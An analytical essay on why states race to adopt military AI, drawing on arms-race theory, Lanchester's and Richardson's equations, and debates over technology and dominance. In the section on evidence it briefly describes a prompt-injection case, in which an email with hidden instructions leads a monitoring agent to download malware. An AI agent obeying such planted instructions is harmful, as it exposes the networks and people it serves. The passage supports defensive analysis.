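# Technological superiority and the arms-race dynamic: why states add AI to military and critical systems at a cost to security

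## The argument in outline

Technological superiority means fielding more capable military equipment and methods than a rival. Many governments now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to provide it. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, collects statements by the presidents of Russia, China and the United States about leading or mastering AI. Vladimir Putin went furthest, predicting that the leader in AI would rule the world. When several rivals hold such expectations, each has a reason to hurry. One worry is that states will put AI into weapons, command networks and infrastructure before anyone knows how to secure it, and will become easier to attack as a result.

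The argument behind the worry has five steps:

1. Better technology lets a state dominate weaker ones.
2. No state can be sure that its rivals will hold back from the technology.
3. So each state adopts it, and because they all do, their relative positions change little.
4. AI is useful only when it has data, connections to other systems and authority to act.
5. Granting these things opens systems that isolation had protected.

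If all five claims hold, rivals give up security for an advantage that none of them keeps. The claim that better technology brings dominance is mostly for historians of war to assess. The claims about what governments can know about one another and how they respond belong to political science. Engineers can test the claims about access and exposure.

### What military AI covers

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defines military AI broadly, as any AI system that a nation's armed forces develop, operate or use. This definition includes much routine software. The American uses listed in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) range from intelligence and weapons to logistics and business processes. Five kinds of system matter most for the argument.

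Image recognition is the most familiar military use of AI. In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from many examples) to find and classify targets in surveillance data. Ukraine's Avengers system finds targets in drone footage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that it identifies roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, a figure that comes from a Ukrainian deputy defence minister.

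A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options, and a person formally makes the decision. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are examples, drawing on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help select targets. Ukraine used another, MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence. In practice, a person in a hurry may approve whatever the system proposes.

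Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can do many tasks, whereas older AI systems each did one. Armed forces can use them to draft plans, summarise reports or write wargame scenarios. Leading American developers at first banned military use of their models but later lifted the ban, so a small state can now license a capability it could not have afforded to build.

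An AI agent is a model that can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. For example, a language model might draft a request for spare parts, while an agent could also check the stock, file the request and email the depot. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe the usual design as a language model connected to tools, outside data sources and a memory, with permission to act and no continuous human supervision.

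Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without a human operator supervising in real time. Many of the weapons armies use today are only partly autonomous. Russia's Lancet, a drone that loiters over an area before diving on a target, carries processors that recognise the target in the last phase of flight. Kempkey and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found that nobody had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

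These systems differ in how much outside access they need. A recognition program can run on a chip inside a drone with no connection to anything else, but an agent that manages supplies needs accounts, passwords and a network to be useful.

### Why designers isolate some systems

An isolated system is one that its designers keep apart from outside networks to protect it. A simple example is a notebook of passwords that a family keeps in a drawer, which a thief could steal, but not from another country. The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, in which a system has no network connection to the outside world. Armed forces isolate networks that hold secrets or carry orders so that an intruder cannot reach them remotely and has to get a person or a device inside the building.

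Operators of physical plant have a further reason, which concerns their operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and factory equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies point out in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that such equipment can harm people and property directly, and they give dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples. Someone who breaks into a treatment works may alter the tap water, which is a more direct physical danger than the theft of files from an office network.

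Few plants are completely sealed, though. Engineers commonly divide them into layers using a scheme called the Purdue Model, with sensors and valves at the bottom, controllers and supervisory systems above them, and business networks at the top. CISA and its partners place language models mostly in the business layers, often working on data that staff have exported from the plant. Small predictive models run in lower layers. So isolation is a matter of degree, and the practical question is how many new crossings between layers a given use of AI requires.

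Isolating a system from outside networks also has drawbacks. Its data stays where it is, engineers must carry updates in by hand, and a specialist elsewhere cannot see what is going wrong. A connected AI system is attractive because it avoids these inconveniences.

### Terms for rivalry and its costs

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up arms unusually fast in response to each other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) adopts a stricter definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace (1979), under which military spending must grow at abnormal rates in two or more nations at once, because of competition between them rather than domestic politics. Scharre, a defence analyst, thinks military AI does not meet this definition.

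Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which describes a situation where the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If a householder buys a large dog, perhaps only to sleep soundly, and the neighbour responds by buying a bigger one, both end up worse off even if neither is hostile. Drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, Scharre adds that a rival's loss of security is not bad in itself, and may even deter an attack, but that problems begin when the rival responds.

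A Red Queen dynamic is competition in which each side must keep improving just to hold its position relative to the other. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. At a concert, for example, the front row stands up to see better, everyone behind stands too, and soon the whole hall is standing with the same view as before. Unlike an arms race, which one side can win, a Red Queen dynamic has no winner while it lasts.

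Adopting a system can create two kinds of security cost. An own cost is harm that falls on the state that adopts the system, such as a breach of its network. A shared cost also falls on others, as an accidental war would.

The distinction matters because the usual explanation of reckless racing covers only one side of it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) starts from a long literature in which competition, combined with harms to outsiders, leads people to take greater risks. That explains why a government might neglect shared harms, but it does much less to explain why a government would weaken its own command network, a loss it has every reason to count. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that countries rushing to win would endanger themselves as much as their opponents, so an argument about lost security has to account for self-inflicted harm too.

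### Inventing, adopting and building the most powerful models

Headlines about "the AI race" treat several contests as one. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five between the United States and China alone, and separates innovation from the integration of AI into national security organisations. The five-step argument requires distinguishing three activities.

Inventing AI means discovering new methods. Adopting it means putting it into everyday use, which is different from buying it. Building the most powerful models means spending vast sums on computing power in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people.

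In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek later built powerful models on that design, and researchers at Xi'an Technological University used one of them to generate military simulations. The inventor, the builder and the adopter were different organisations, and the inventor was in a rival country. Writers at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, conclude that AI ideas cross borders too freely for anyone to hoard them, so the advantage goes to whoever has the resources to build on them and field the results fastest.

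The race to build the most powerful models has its own dangers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three: a rival may pull ahead, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of what it builds. They also judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Even if they are right, that may be a poor guide to China's adoption of AI, because in 2020 China made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, an official part of its military modernisation.

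The five claims are mainly about adoption, because a state can weaken its own defences with a two-year-old model that someone else built. Many people in defence also see adoption as the competition that matters most. Senior national security figures interviewed by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for *AI and International Security* (2026) often described it as the decisive factor. One of them, the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared a military unable to absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The interviewers wrote for OpenAI, which has an interest in armed forces adopting AI. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* likewise expects a three-month lead in model quality to vanish if the other side deploys its models faster. The US defence secretary signed a strategy based on the premise that speed wins in January 2026.

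The race to build more powerful AI models is connected to the race to adopt AI for military use, because better models give armed forces more to adopt. Pruet and colleagues expect general models to take over jobs that specialised military AI does now.

### What would support or break each claim

Supporting the claim about dominance requires cases in which the better-equipped side won because of its equipment, not because it was also richer or more numerous. Cases in which a worse-equipped side used its technology better would count against the claim. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* may describe such a case. It argues that shortages pushed Russia into AI choices that worked better in Ukraine than those of the better-supplied West. *AI and Arms Races*, from the European affairs think tank CEPA, questions the link between technology and dominance altogether, arguing that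 adopting AI promises economic benefits but not necessarily military strength.

Whether states can trust one another to hold back depends on what they can observe. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI, unlike missiles, cannot be counted, and measures of its abilities are unreliable even when the systems are not secret. A history of secret programmes that inspectors missed would strengthen this claim. A working method of verification would weaken it, as would cases where rivals noticed a state's restraint and matched it.

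The argument claims that every state adopts AI because its rivals do, and that none gains an advantage. The best evidence for the first claim would be records of governments deciding to field a system because a rival had done so. Similar purchases at similar times prove little because, as Kempkey and colleagues concede, much spending on autonomous systems may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened anyway. The second claim fails if one state gains a lead and keeps it, in which case that state might reasonably accept some loss of security in exchange. Adoption may also be slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes successful trials that never spread through the organisation.

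Engineers could test the claim about access by comparing how well an AI system does the same job with and without outside connections. There is already some evidence against the strong version of the claim. CISA and its partners note that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models locally. An air-gapped network can also host a language model, although the model and its updates still have to come from outside the network.

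Successful attacks, in tests and in the field, would support the claim that adding AI makes systems more exposed. The six agencies hold that every component of an agent widens the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. In their example of prompt injection, an attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions to an agent that monitors incoming email, and the agent downloads malicious software. But the longer scenarios in their guidance are hypothetical, and a list of possible attacks does not show how often they succeed. The claim would be weaker if strict limits on an agent's permissions proved to be enough protection, or if AI helped defenders fix more vulnerabilities than it introduced. The agencies advise against ever giving agents broad access to critical systems, but they observe that agents increasingly operate in defence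 and infrastructure.

One step of the argument can be false while the others are true. Better technology might not bring dominance, but states would still rush to adopt AI if their leaders believed that it did. The engineering claims do not depend on rivalry between states, since a water company that connects an AI system to its pumps to save money takes on the same security risk as one that does so for national security. States could also compete as fiercely as the argument assumes without losing any security, if the AI they wanted ran well inside sealed networks.

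Kempkey and colleagues assess each step of a related argument separately. They regard it as close to certain that smaller wars speed the spread of military AI, but as an open question whether this makes war between great powers more likely. They are even more tentative about whether war pushes armed forces into deploying AI that they cannot fully control. Their answer depends on how steep the safety-performance trade-off is, meaning how much riskier a system becomes as it gets more capable or arrives earlier. It also depends on whether the appeal of speed outweighs armed forces' long-standing desire for equipment that does what they expect.

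## Does better technology let one state dominate another?

The Battle of Omdurman is one of the strongest examples supporting the claim that technology decides wars. On 2 September 1898, in Sudan, a British-led army with Maxim machine guns and Lee-Enfield rifles faced the forces of the Mahdist state, which attacked across open ground in daylight. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, puts the losses at 11,000 Mahdists and 49 of the British-led troops.

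The Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, looked like a modern repeat. Beckley notes that American tank rounds pierced Iraqi T-72 tanks from up to 3,700 metres away, while Iraqi rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to slow an American tank. According to Biddle's *Military Power* (2006), the closest pre-war forecast of American losses was more than double the real figure, most were over ten times too high, and some official projections were more than 200 times too high. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) gives a figure of about 240 coalition dead among some 795,000 troops. There is no reliable count of the Iraqi dead, but common estimates are in the low tens of thousands.

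In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argued that nineteenth-century inventions made conquest cheap enough to attempt. Steamboats carried guns up rivers, and quinine kept the crews alive. About a third of the Europeans on an 1841 expedition up the Niger died, mostly of fever, but the crew of the steamer *Pleiad* took quinine in 1854 and all came home. Europeans then won battles with quick-firing rifles and used telegraph cables and railways to hold the conquered territory together. By Headrick's figures, Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, 67 per cent in 1878 and 84 per cent in 1914.

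### Why Europe led in gunpowder weapons

Europe's advantage in guns began before the steamboat, even though gunpowder was invented in China. The economic historian Philip Hoffman offered an explanation in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012). Historians had usually pointed to competition among European rulers, but rulers elsewhere competed too, so Hoffman modelled war as a tournament and asked when such competition leads to better weapons.

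Two rulers want a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. To enter, each pays a fixed cost F for an army and a tax system. Each then chooses an amount of military effort, z, which costs c per unit. A ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total effort, so the first ruler expects to gain:

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − F

The first ruler keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected winnings. When both rulers do this, total effort settles at P/(c₁ + c₂). With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit for each ruler, each spends 25, so their combined spending equals half the value of the prize. Each expects to gain 25, less the fixed cost.

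If the second ruler's cost doubles, perhaps because taxes are harder to collect, that ruler's expected gain falls to about 11, less the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is 15, the second ruler doesn't fight, so the first has no opponent and military effort stops.

In the model, weapons improve through learning by doing. The more effort rulers put into war, the more chances they have to find a better gun, ship or drill. After each war, both sides copy the best of what they saw and use it in the next one. A region pulls ahead if its rulers fight often, spend heavily, spend on gunpowder in particular and face few obstacles to copying one another. Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. China had long periods with no rival of similar size, and its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use. EH.Net's review of Hoffman's book, *Why Did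 Europe Conquer the World?*, finds the argument about China convincing. The review adds that China collected little tax and that defending against nomads left less money for navies.

The model implies that a technology race may not give any competitor a lasting lead over the others. France, Spain and England kept copying each other, so none of them stayed ahead for long, and no European state controlled Europe for long. They did gain a lasting lead over people outside the tournament. Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* credits Europeans with conquering or colonising more than 80 per cent of the world between 1492 and 1914.

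### Quality against numbers

How much better must equipment be to make up for having fewer troops? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out an answer in 1914. Suppose that everyone in two forces, A and B, can see and shoot at the other side. Each soldier in A puts α enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in B puts β out of action. Each force then shrinks at a rate that depends on the size and quality of the other:

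dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves αA dA = βB dB. If the forces start at sizes A₀ and B₀, integrating gives:

α(A₀² − A²) = β(B₀² − B²)

Under Lanchester's square law, side A wins if αA₀² is larger than βB₀², where A₀ and B₀ are the two sides' initial numbers and α and β are the effectiveness of their weapons. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. An army outnumbered two to one therefore needs weapons four times as effective to break even.

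If 1,000 soldiers fight 2,000 opponents with weapons three times as effective as their opponents', their strength is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million, against 4 million for the other side. The smaller army loses everyone, and half the larger one survives. The smaller army would win if the larger one arrived in two halves and fought one half at a time, or if the fighting consisted of single combats. In single combats, extra soldiers have to wait their turn, so doubling an army's numbers helps only as much as doubling the effectiveness of its weapons.

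| How the armies fight | Survivors of the 1,000 better-equipped troops | Survivors of the 2,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 0 | 1,000 |
| The 2,000 arrive in two halves, one after the other | 577 | 0 |
| Single combats | 333 | 0 |

Beckley quotes a Finnish saying: each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but what happens when the eleventh turns up? Under the square law, a tenfold advantage in quality offsets only about a threefold disadvantage in numbers, so four Russians for each Finn would be enough to outweigh it.

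Real battles break nearly all of Lanchester's assumptions. Soldiers hide, armies retreat long before they are destroyed, and reinforcements arrive. Tests of the law have given mixed results. In 1954 the mathematician J. H. Engel fitted the equations closely to American troop strength on Iwo Jima in 1945, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese side. Researchers who later used daily records for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes could not convincingly fit either the square law or the one-for-one version.

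The equations help explain Omdurman. Most of the Mahdists never got close enough to hurt anyone, so their effectiveness, β, was almost zero, and no number of extra men could have made up for that. Iraqi tank crews whose shells bounced off their targets had a similar problem. But β was also low at Omdurman because the Mahdists charged in daylight across open ground. Their leaders had considered a night attack, which would have taken away much of the advantage of long-range rifles, so effectiveness in Lanchester's sense depends partly on what the enemy chooses to do.

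### How armies use their equipment

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues that by 1914 firepower had become so deadly that moving in a mass across open ground was suicidal, and that weapons since then have mainly extended the distance at which exposed troops can be killed. Armies survive by using what he calls the modern system, which combines cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing fire, small units that manoeuvre independently, and different arms working together. Commanders also keep reserves and defend in depth. An army that does all this well avoids much of the effect of an opponent's better weapons, but many armies find it too difficult or too politically damaging.

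Biddle therefore predicts that new weapons will widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that have not. He expects outcomes between two armies that have both mastered it to change little over time.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle argued that Iraq's army in 1991 was well equipped but fought badly. Iraqi crews, he wrote, piled loose sand around their tanks, which marked their positions and gave no protection, and units posted too few lookouts. US Marines in older M60 tanks, without the best armour or sights, also had very few losses. Biddle reran one of the war's tank battles in a computer simulation. American losses rose sharply when he corrected the Iraqi mistakes, and they also rose when he removed the American technical advantages. He concluded that losses as low as the actual ones required both a gap in skill and a gap in technology. Thomas Keaney,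 who had helped write the US Air Force's survey of the air campaign, replied that Biddle gave too little credit to the weeks of bombing before the ground attack.

Biddle also cites Afghanistan in 2001. Near the village of Bai Beche, Taliban fighters survived more than two days of American bombing, and allied Afghan troops had to overrun them on the ground. Biddle accepts that the air strikes were critical, but he sees them as support for a fairly traditional ground battle.

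His most quoted claim is that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting real outcomes. The materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars. Beckley accepts this count but argues that states seldom start wars they obviously cannot win, so the wars that happen tend to pair a stronger side with a more determined one. Similarly, weight is a poor predictor of who wins a boxing match because boxers fight within weight classes, but it would still matter if a flyweight fought a heavyweight.

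Beckley also objects that Biddle tested battles by comparing casualty ratios, which reflect how good each soldier is, with measures of total resources, which reflect how many soldiers and weapons a state has. Beckley used income per person instead, with a data set of 381 battles since 1900 that Biddle and Stephen Long had cleaned up. Richer sides consistently inflicted more losses than they suffered. In a regression on 223 of the battles, relative income remained significant at the 1 per cent level after he controlled for troop numbers, equipment levels, education, culture, democracy and relations between soldiers and civilian leaders. Education stopped being significant once he included income. A separate data set of wars between pairs of states from 1898 to 1987 showed the same pattern.

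Beckley's results are good evidence that rich states fight better, but weaker evidence that technology is the reason. None of his variables compares the quality of the two sides' weapons. His theory is that richer states have both better equipment and more skilled soldiers, so their advantage could come from either or both. The full model also explains only 46 per cent of the variation in loss ratios.

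Biddle's theory is also limited to fighting over territory on land, and he explicitly excludes naval war, guerrilla war, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons. It is therefore of little help with submarines or computer networks, where it is much less clear what taking cover would mean. A 2005 review of *Military Power* gives a modest version of the thesis, in which how forces are used matters as much as numbers and technology, so technology still matters a great deal.

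### Weaker sides that won

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputed the usual account of European expansion, arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa from about 1500 to the late eighteenth century. Their small expeditions relied on local allies, on disease in the Americas, and on deferring to Asian rulers who could have crushed them. Cortés took the Aztec capital with hundreds of Spaniards and many thousands of indigenous allies. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, it lost and had to ask for pardon.

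Sharman's criticism weakens Hoffman's argument more than Headrick's, because Headrick's figures put most of Europe's expansion after 1800, when steam and industry gave Europeans a far greater advantage than gunpowder had. Hoffman could answer that Europeans led at sea and in fortification well before 1800, even if they seldom had enough troops overseas to conquer a large state on land. Sharman replies to both that the history should not stop in 1914, because European empires collapsed after 1945, when their technical advantages over their colonies were still enormous.

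Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted such defeats. His study *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covered 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The stronger side won about 71 per cent of them, but its record got steadily worse:

| Period | Share of conflicts the weaker side won |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 55% |

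Arreguín-Toft attributed the wins to how the two sides' strategies matched up. When both sides fought in the same way, such as army against army, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, such as guerrilla war against a conventional attack, the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time.

These numbers are not a direct test of technology, because Arreguín-Toft measured strength by population and the size of the armed forces. Beckley's point about determination also applies here. The United States still had superior technology when it left Vietnam, and it left because winning mattered more to North Vietnam. Still, governments usually want better weapons for a political purpose, and by the late twentieth century overwhelming strength often failed to achieve such purposes.

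### Owning a technology and gaining from it

Fascist Italy shows that high military spending does not guarantee modern equipment. Beckley reports that Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States in the mid-1930s, but entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft. The Soviet Union had better equipment but struggled to use it. Its T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so crews could rarely train in the tanks.

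In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz theorises that a state's capacity to adopt a military innovation has a financial part and an organisational part. The financial part depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational part depends on how much an armed force must change to use the innovation, and whether the force is willing to change. Old organisations that have a narrow idea of their job and little money for experiments change slowly.

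Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise. Britain's navy pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to strike with many carriers at once, and few other states ever did the same. An early adopter can keep such a lead for decades. Innovations that are cheap and need little reorganisation spread quickly and give nobody much of an advantage. A cheap technology that demands a lot of reorganisation can threaten a rich state's position, because a poorer and more flexible rival may adopt it first.

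Jeffrey Ding studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that eventually affect most of an economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argued that the countries that spread these technologies widely gained the most from them, even when other countries had invented them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding credits American schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next over several decades.

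Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose advances have often shifted the military balance between states more than particular weapons have. They cite the marine chronometer, which was built for merchant shipping but let navies determine their longitude and reach countries that had previously been safe from them. They also note that factory owners first used electricity simply as a replacement for central mechanical power, and suggest that people may now be making the same mistake with AI.

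If Ding is right about AI, a state gains much less than it might expect from inventing the best model. An advantage in adoption could last, because a rival can copy a model far more quickly than it can train a generation of officers and engineers to use one.

### How large and how lasting an AI lead could be

Some writers expect AI to break these historical patterns. Pruet and colleagues point to two widely read forecasts, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which describe how even a small initial lead could become decisive because AI would speed up research, including research on AI itself. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a rival might have no time to copy the leader's advances before the leader used them. A third work, *Superintelligence Strategy*, treats the prospect of one state dominating the rest as a threat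 that other states would not accept.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and are valuable because they are hard to find. Before the last of them was first deployed, detection would already be fifty years ahead of what anyone had expected by the end of the submarine's working life. A state with that technology and no equally advanced rival might have an advantage on the scale of Omdurman. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues list AI's real effect on military science among the main unknowns.

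The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any lead would last. AI is software with both civilian and military uses, and it spreads quickly. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He argues that it would be foolish to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months.

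Abiri's evidence is strong against the idea that either country was far ahead in 2025, but it only partly rebuts the forecasts that a *small* lead will be enough once AI can do research by itself. The figure also compares chatbots on a public leaderboard, where two countries' models can score almost the same even if one country has far more computing power to run its models or far better data from its own sensors. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. If it does, stealing or copying a model would not close the gap.

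Beckley gives another reason why copying may be slower than it looks. Modern armed forces depend on systems that link weapons to sensors, satellites and command centres, and a state cannot copy these systems one piece at a time. Some earlier weapons were quicker to copy. Germany needed only three years to produce its own version of Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, and the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States. Military AI is useful largely as part of linked systems, so a rival that copies a model still lacks the rest of the system.

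The wartime evidence so far is suggestive. The Belfer Center's study group credits Palantir's software with helping Ukraine strike Russian positions precisely during the liberation of Kherson in 2022, but it does not estimate what would have happened without the software. The group also argues that AI in cheap autonomous weapons has made numbers important again, after precise weapons seemed to make them unimportant in the 1990s. Lanchester's square law gives this argument some support. If AI lets a state field ten times as many drones of the same quality, the state's strength under the law rises a hundredfold, whereas making each drone ten times as effective raises it only tenfold. The advantage would then go to the state that can build the most drones, which may not be the one with the best AI.

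Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. They judged that output on this scale from the most advanced general models had not changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not yet capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them.

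## How one state's adoption presses the next

A government that doubts AI will bring dominance may still adopt it because a rival has. The idea that competitors must keep changing just to stay level began in biology, with a study of fossils.

### The Red Queen in biology

The American biologist Leigh Van Valen found that groups of living things do not become more likely to die out as they get older, though he had wanted to show that they do, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*. His paper *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) used the lifespans of about 25,000 groups. He counted how many had lasted at least 10 million years, 20 million years and so on, then plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale. A constant risk of extinction gives a straight line on this scale, and most of his lines were close to straight.

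The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* reproduces Van Valen's figures for brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals. Of 180 extinct families that lasted at least 10 million years, only four lasted more than 250 million years. If the risk of extinction were constant, half of the remaining families would die out about every 44 million years, however old they were. Van Valen noted in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979) that the risk differs between kinds of animals.

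This was puzzling because an old group has had longer to adapt and ought to be safer. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. Resources are limited, so one species' gain is a loss to others, and no species becomes safer for long. He named the idea after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that Van Valen was writing about extinction, and that later biologists generalized the idea to fitness.

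His measurements have held up better than his explanation, but both are disputed. The Digital Atlas objects that extinction rates have varied enormously, most obviously during mass extinctions, and that one species rarely drives another to extinction. Lions and hyenas have fought each other for about three million years, and neither has changed much. The biologist Anthony Barnosky proposed a Court Jester in place of the Red Queen because he thought unpredictable changes in climate and landscape mattered more than competition.

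In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how two competitors can drive each other's evolution. If foxes get faster, slow rabbits die and the survivors breed faster rabbits, which in turn favours faster foxes. The escalation can run away, but the two sides need not be under equal pressure. A rabbit that loses the chase loses its life, while the fox loses only its dinner, so rabbits may evolve faster. They called this the life-dinner principle. A small country facing conquest is in a similar position to the rabbit.

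Rabbits evolve in response only to foxes that exist, while a government can arm against a weapon that its rival has merely planned, or one that it wrongly imagines. But governments can also see where an arms race is heading and agree to stop. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because each expected the other to respond to such defences by building more missiles.

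### The security dilemma step by step

*Cooperation under the security dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the best-known account of why such agreements are difficult. Even if two states both want peace, no world government can enforce a promise between them, and neither can be sure who will govern the other in ten years. If one buys weapons as insurance, the other can see the weapons but not the motive, so it buys some too. The first state then has evidence that it was right to worry.

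Some made-up numbers show how much trust restraint requires. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, and arming while the rival holds back is worth 3, because weapons cost money. If both arm, each gets 2, and a state that holds back while its rival arms gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds.

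If being caught unarmed means conquest, worth −6 rather than 0, p has to be above eight-ninths. A state may then no longer trust its rival enough to hold back, even though neither has become more aggressive. Forecasts that even a small AI lead could be decisive add to this pressure whether or not they are right, because they raise the loss a state expects if it waits while its rival arms.

Jervis also considered the harder case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by exploiting the other's restraint. He argued that cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side gains little, when being exploited does little harm, and when both sides would lose a lot by failing to cooperate.

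He then added two variables that depend on geography and technology. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. One way to judge this is to ask how much a state must spend on defence to cancel out each extra dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. Together they give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
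|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and threaten each other | A dilemma remains, but both states can be fairly secure |
| **Weapons look different** | Attack is tempting, but a peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys | Safest |

Military AI mostly belongs in the top row, because software that recognises tanks is equally useful to an invader and a defender, and a rival cannot tell which use its owner has in mind. The choice of column is harder, because it depends on whether AI favours attack or defence. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that drones seemed to be making Ukraine's front lines more static, which favours defence, because neither side could gather troops for an assault without being seen. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could favour attack by finding hidden nuclear forces or helping to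 invent biological weapons, though they also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent.

The political scientist Keir Lieber doubts that analysts can reliably sort weapons into offensive and defensive. Researchers also disagree about whether an advantage for attack always makes things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is intermediate, rather than when attack is strongest. If that is right, a technology that moves the balance a little way towards attack could do more harm than one that moves it all the way.

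### Why states copy successful rivals

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, offered an explanation in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) for something the security dilemma leaves unexplained, which is why states so often respond to a rival with the same weapon. He argued that states have to look after themselves and suffer if they fall behind, so they copy what worked for the most successful. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other main continental powers and Japan copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned for war. Britain and the United States did not because, Waltz argued, they were outside the immediate competition.

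Waltz compared this to a market in which firms copy the market leader or go bankrupt. But he noted that states disappear far less often than firms, so a state can be inefficient for decades and survive. The pressure to copy therefore depends largely on leaders' fears, which can be mistaken. A state that wants to copy may also be unable to, because it lacks the money or organisation that Horowitz described.

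### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, turned the process into mathematics. In *Arms and Insecurity*, published in 1960 after his death, x and y are the military spending of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and a and b measure how much the burden of each country's own spending holds it back. The last terms, g and h, stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Spending settles if ab is larger than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Otherwise it can grow without limit.

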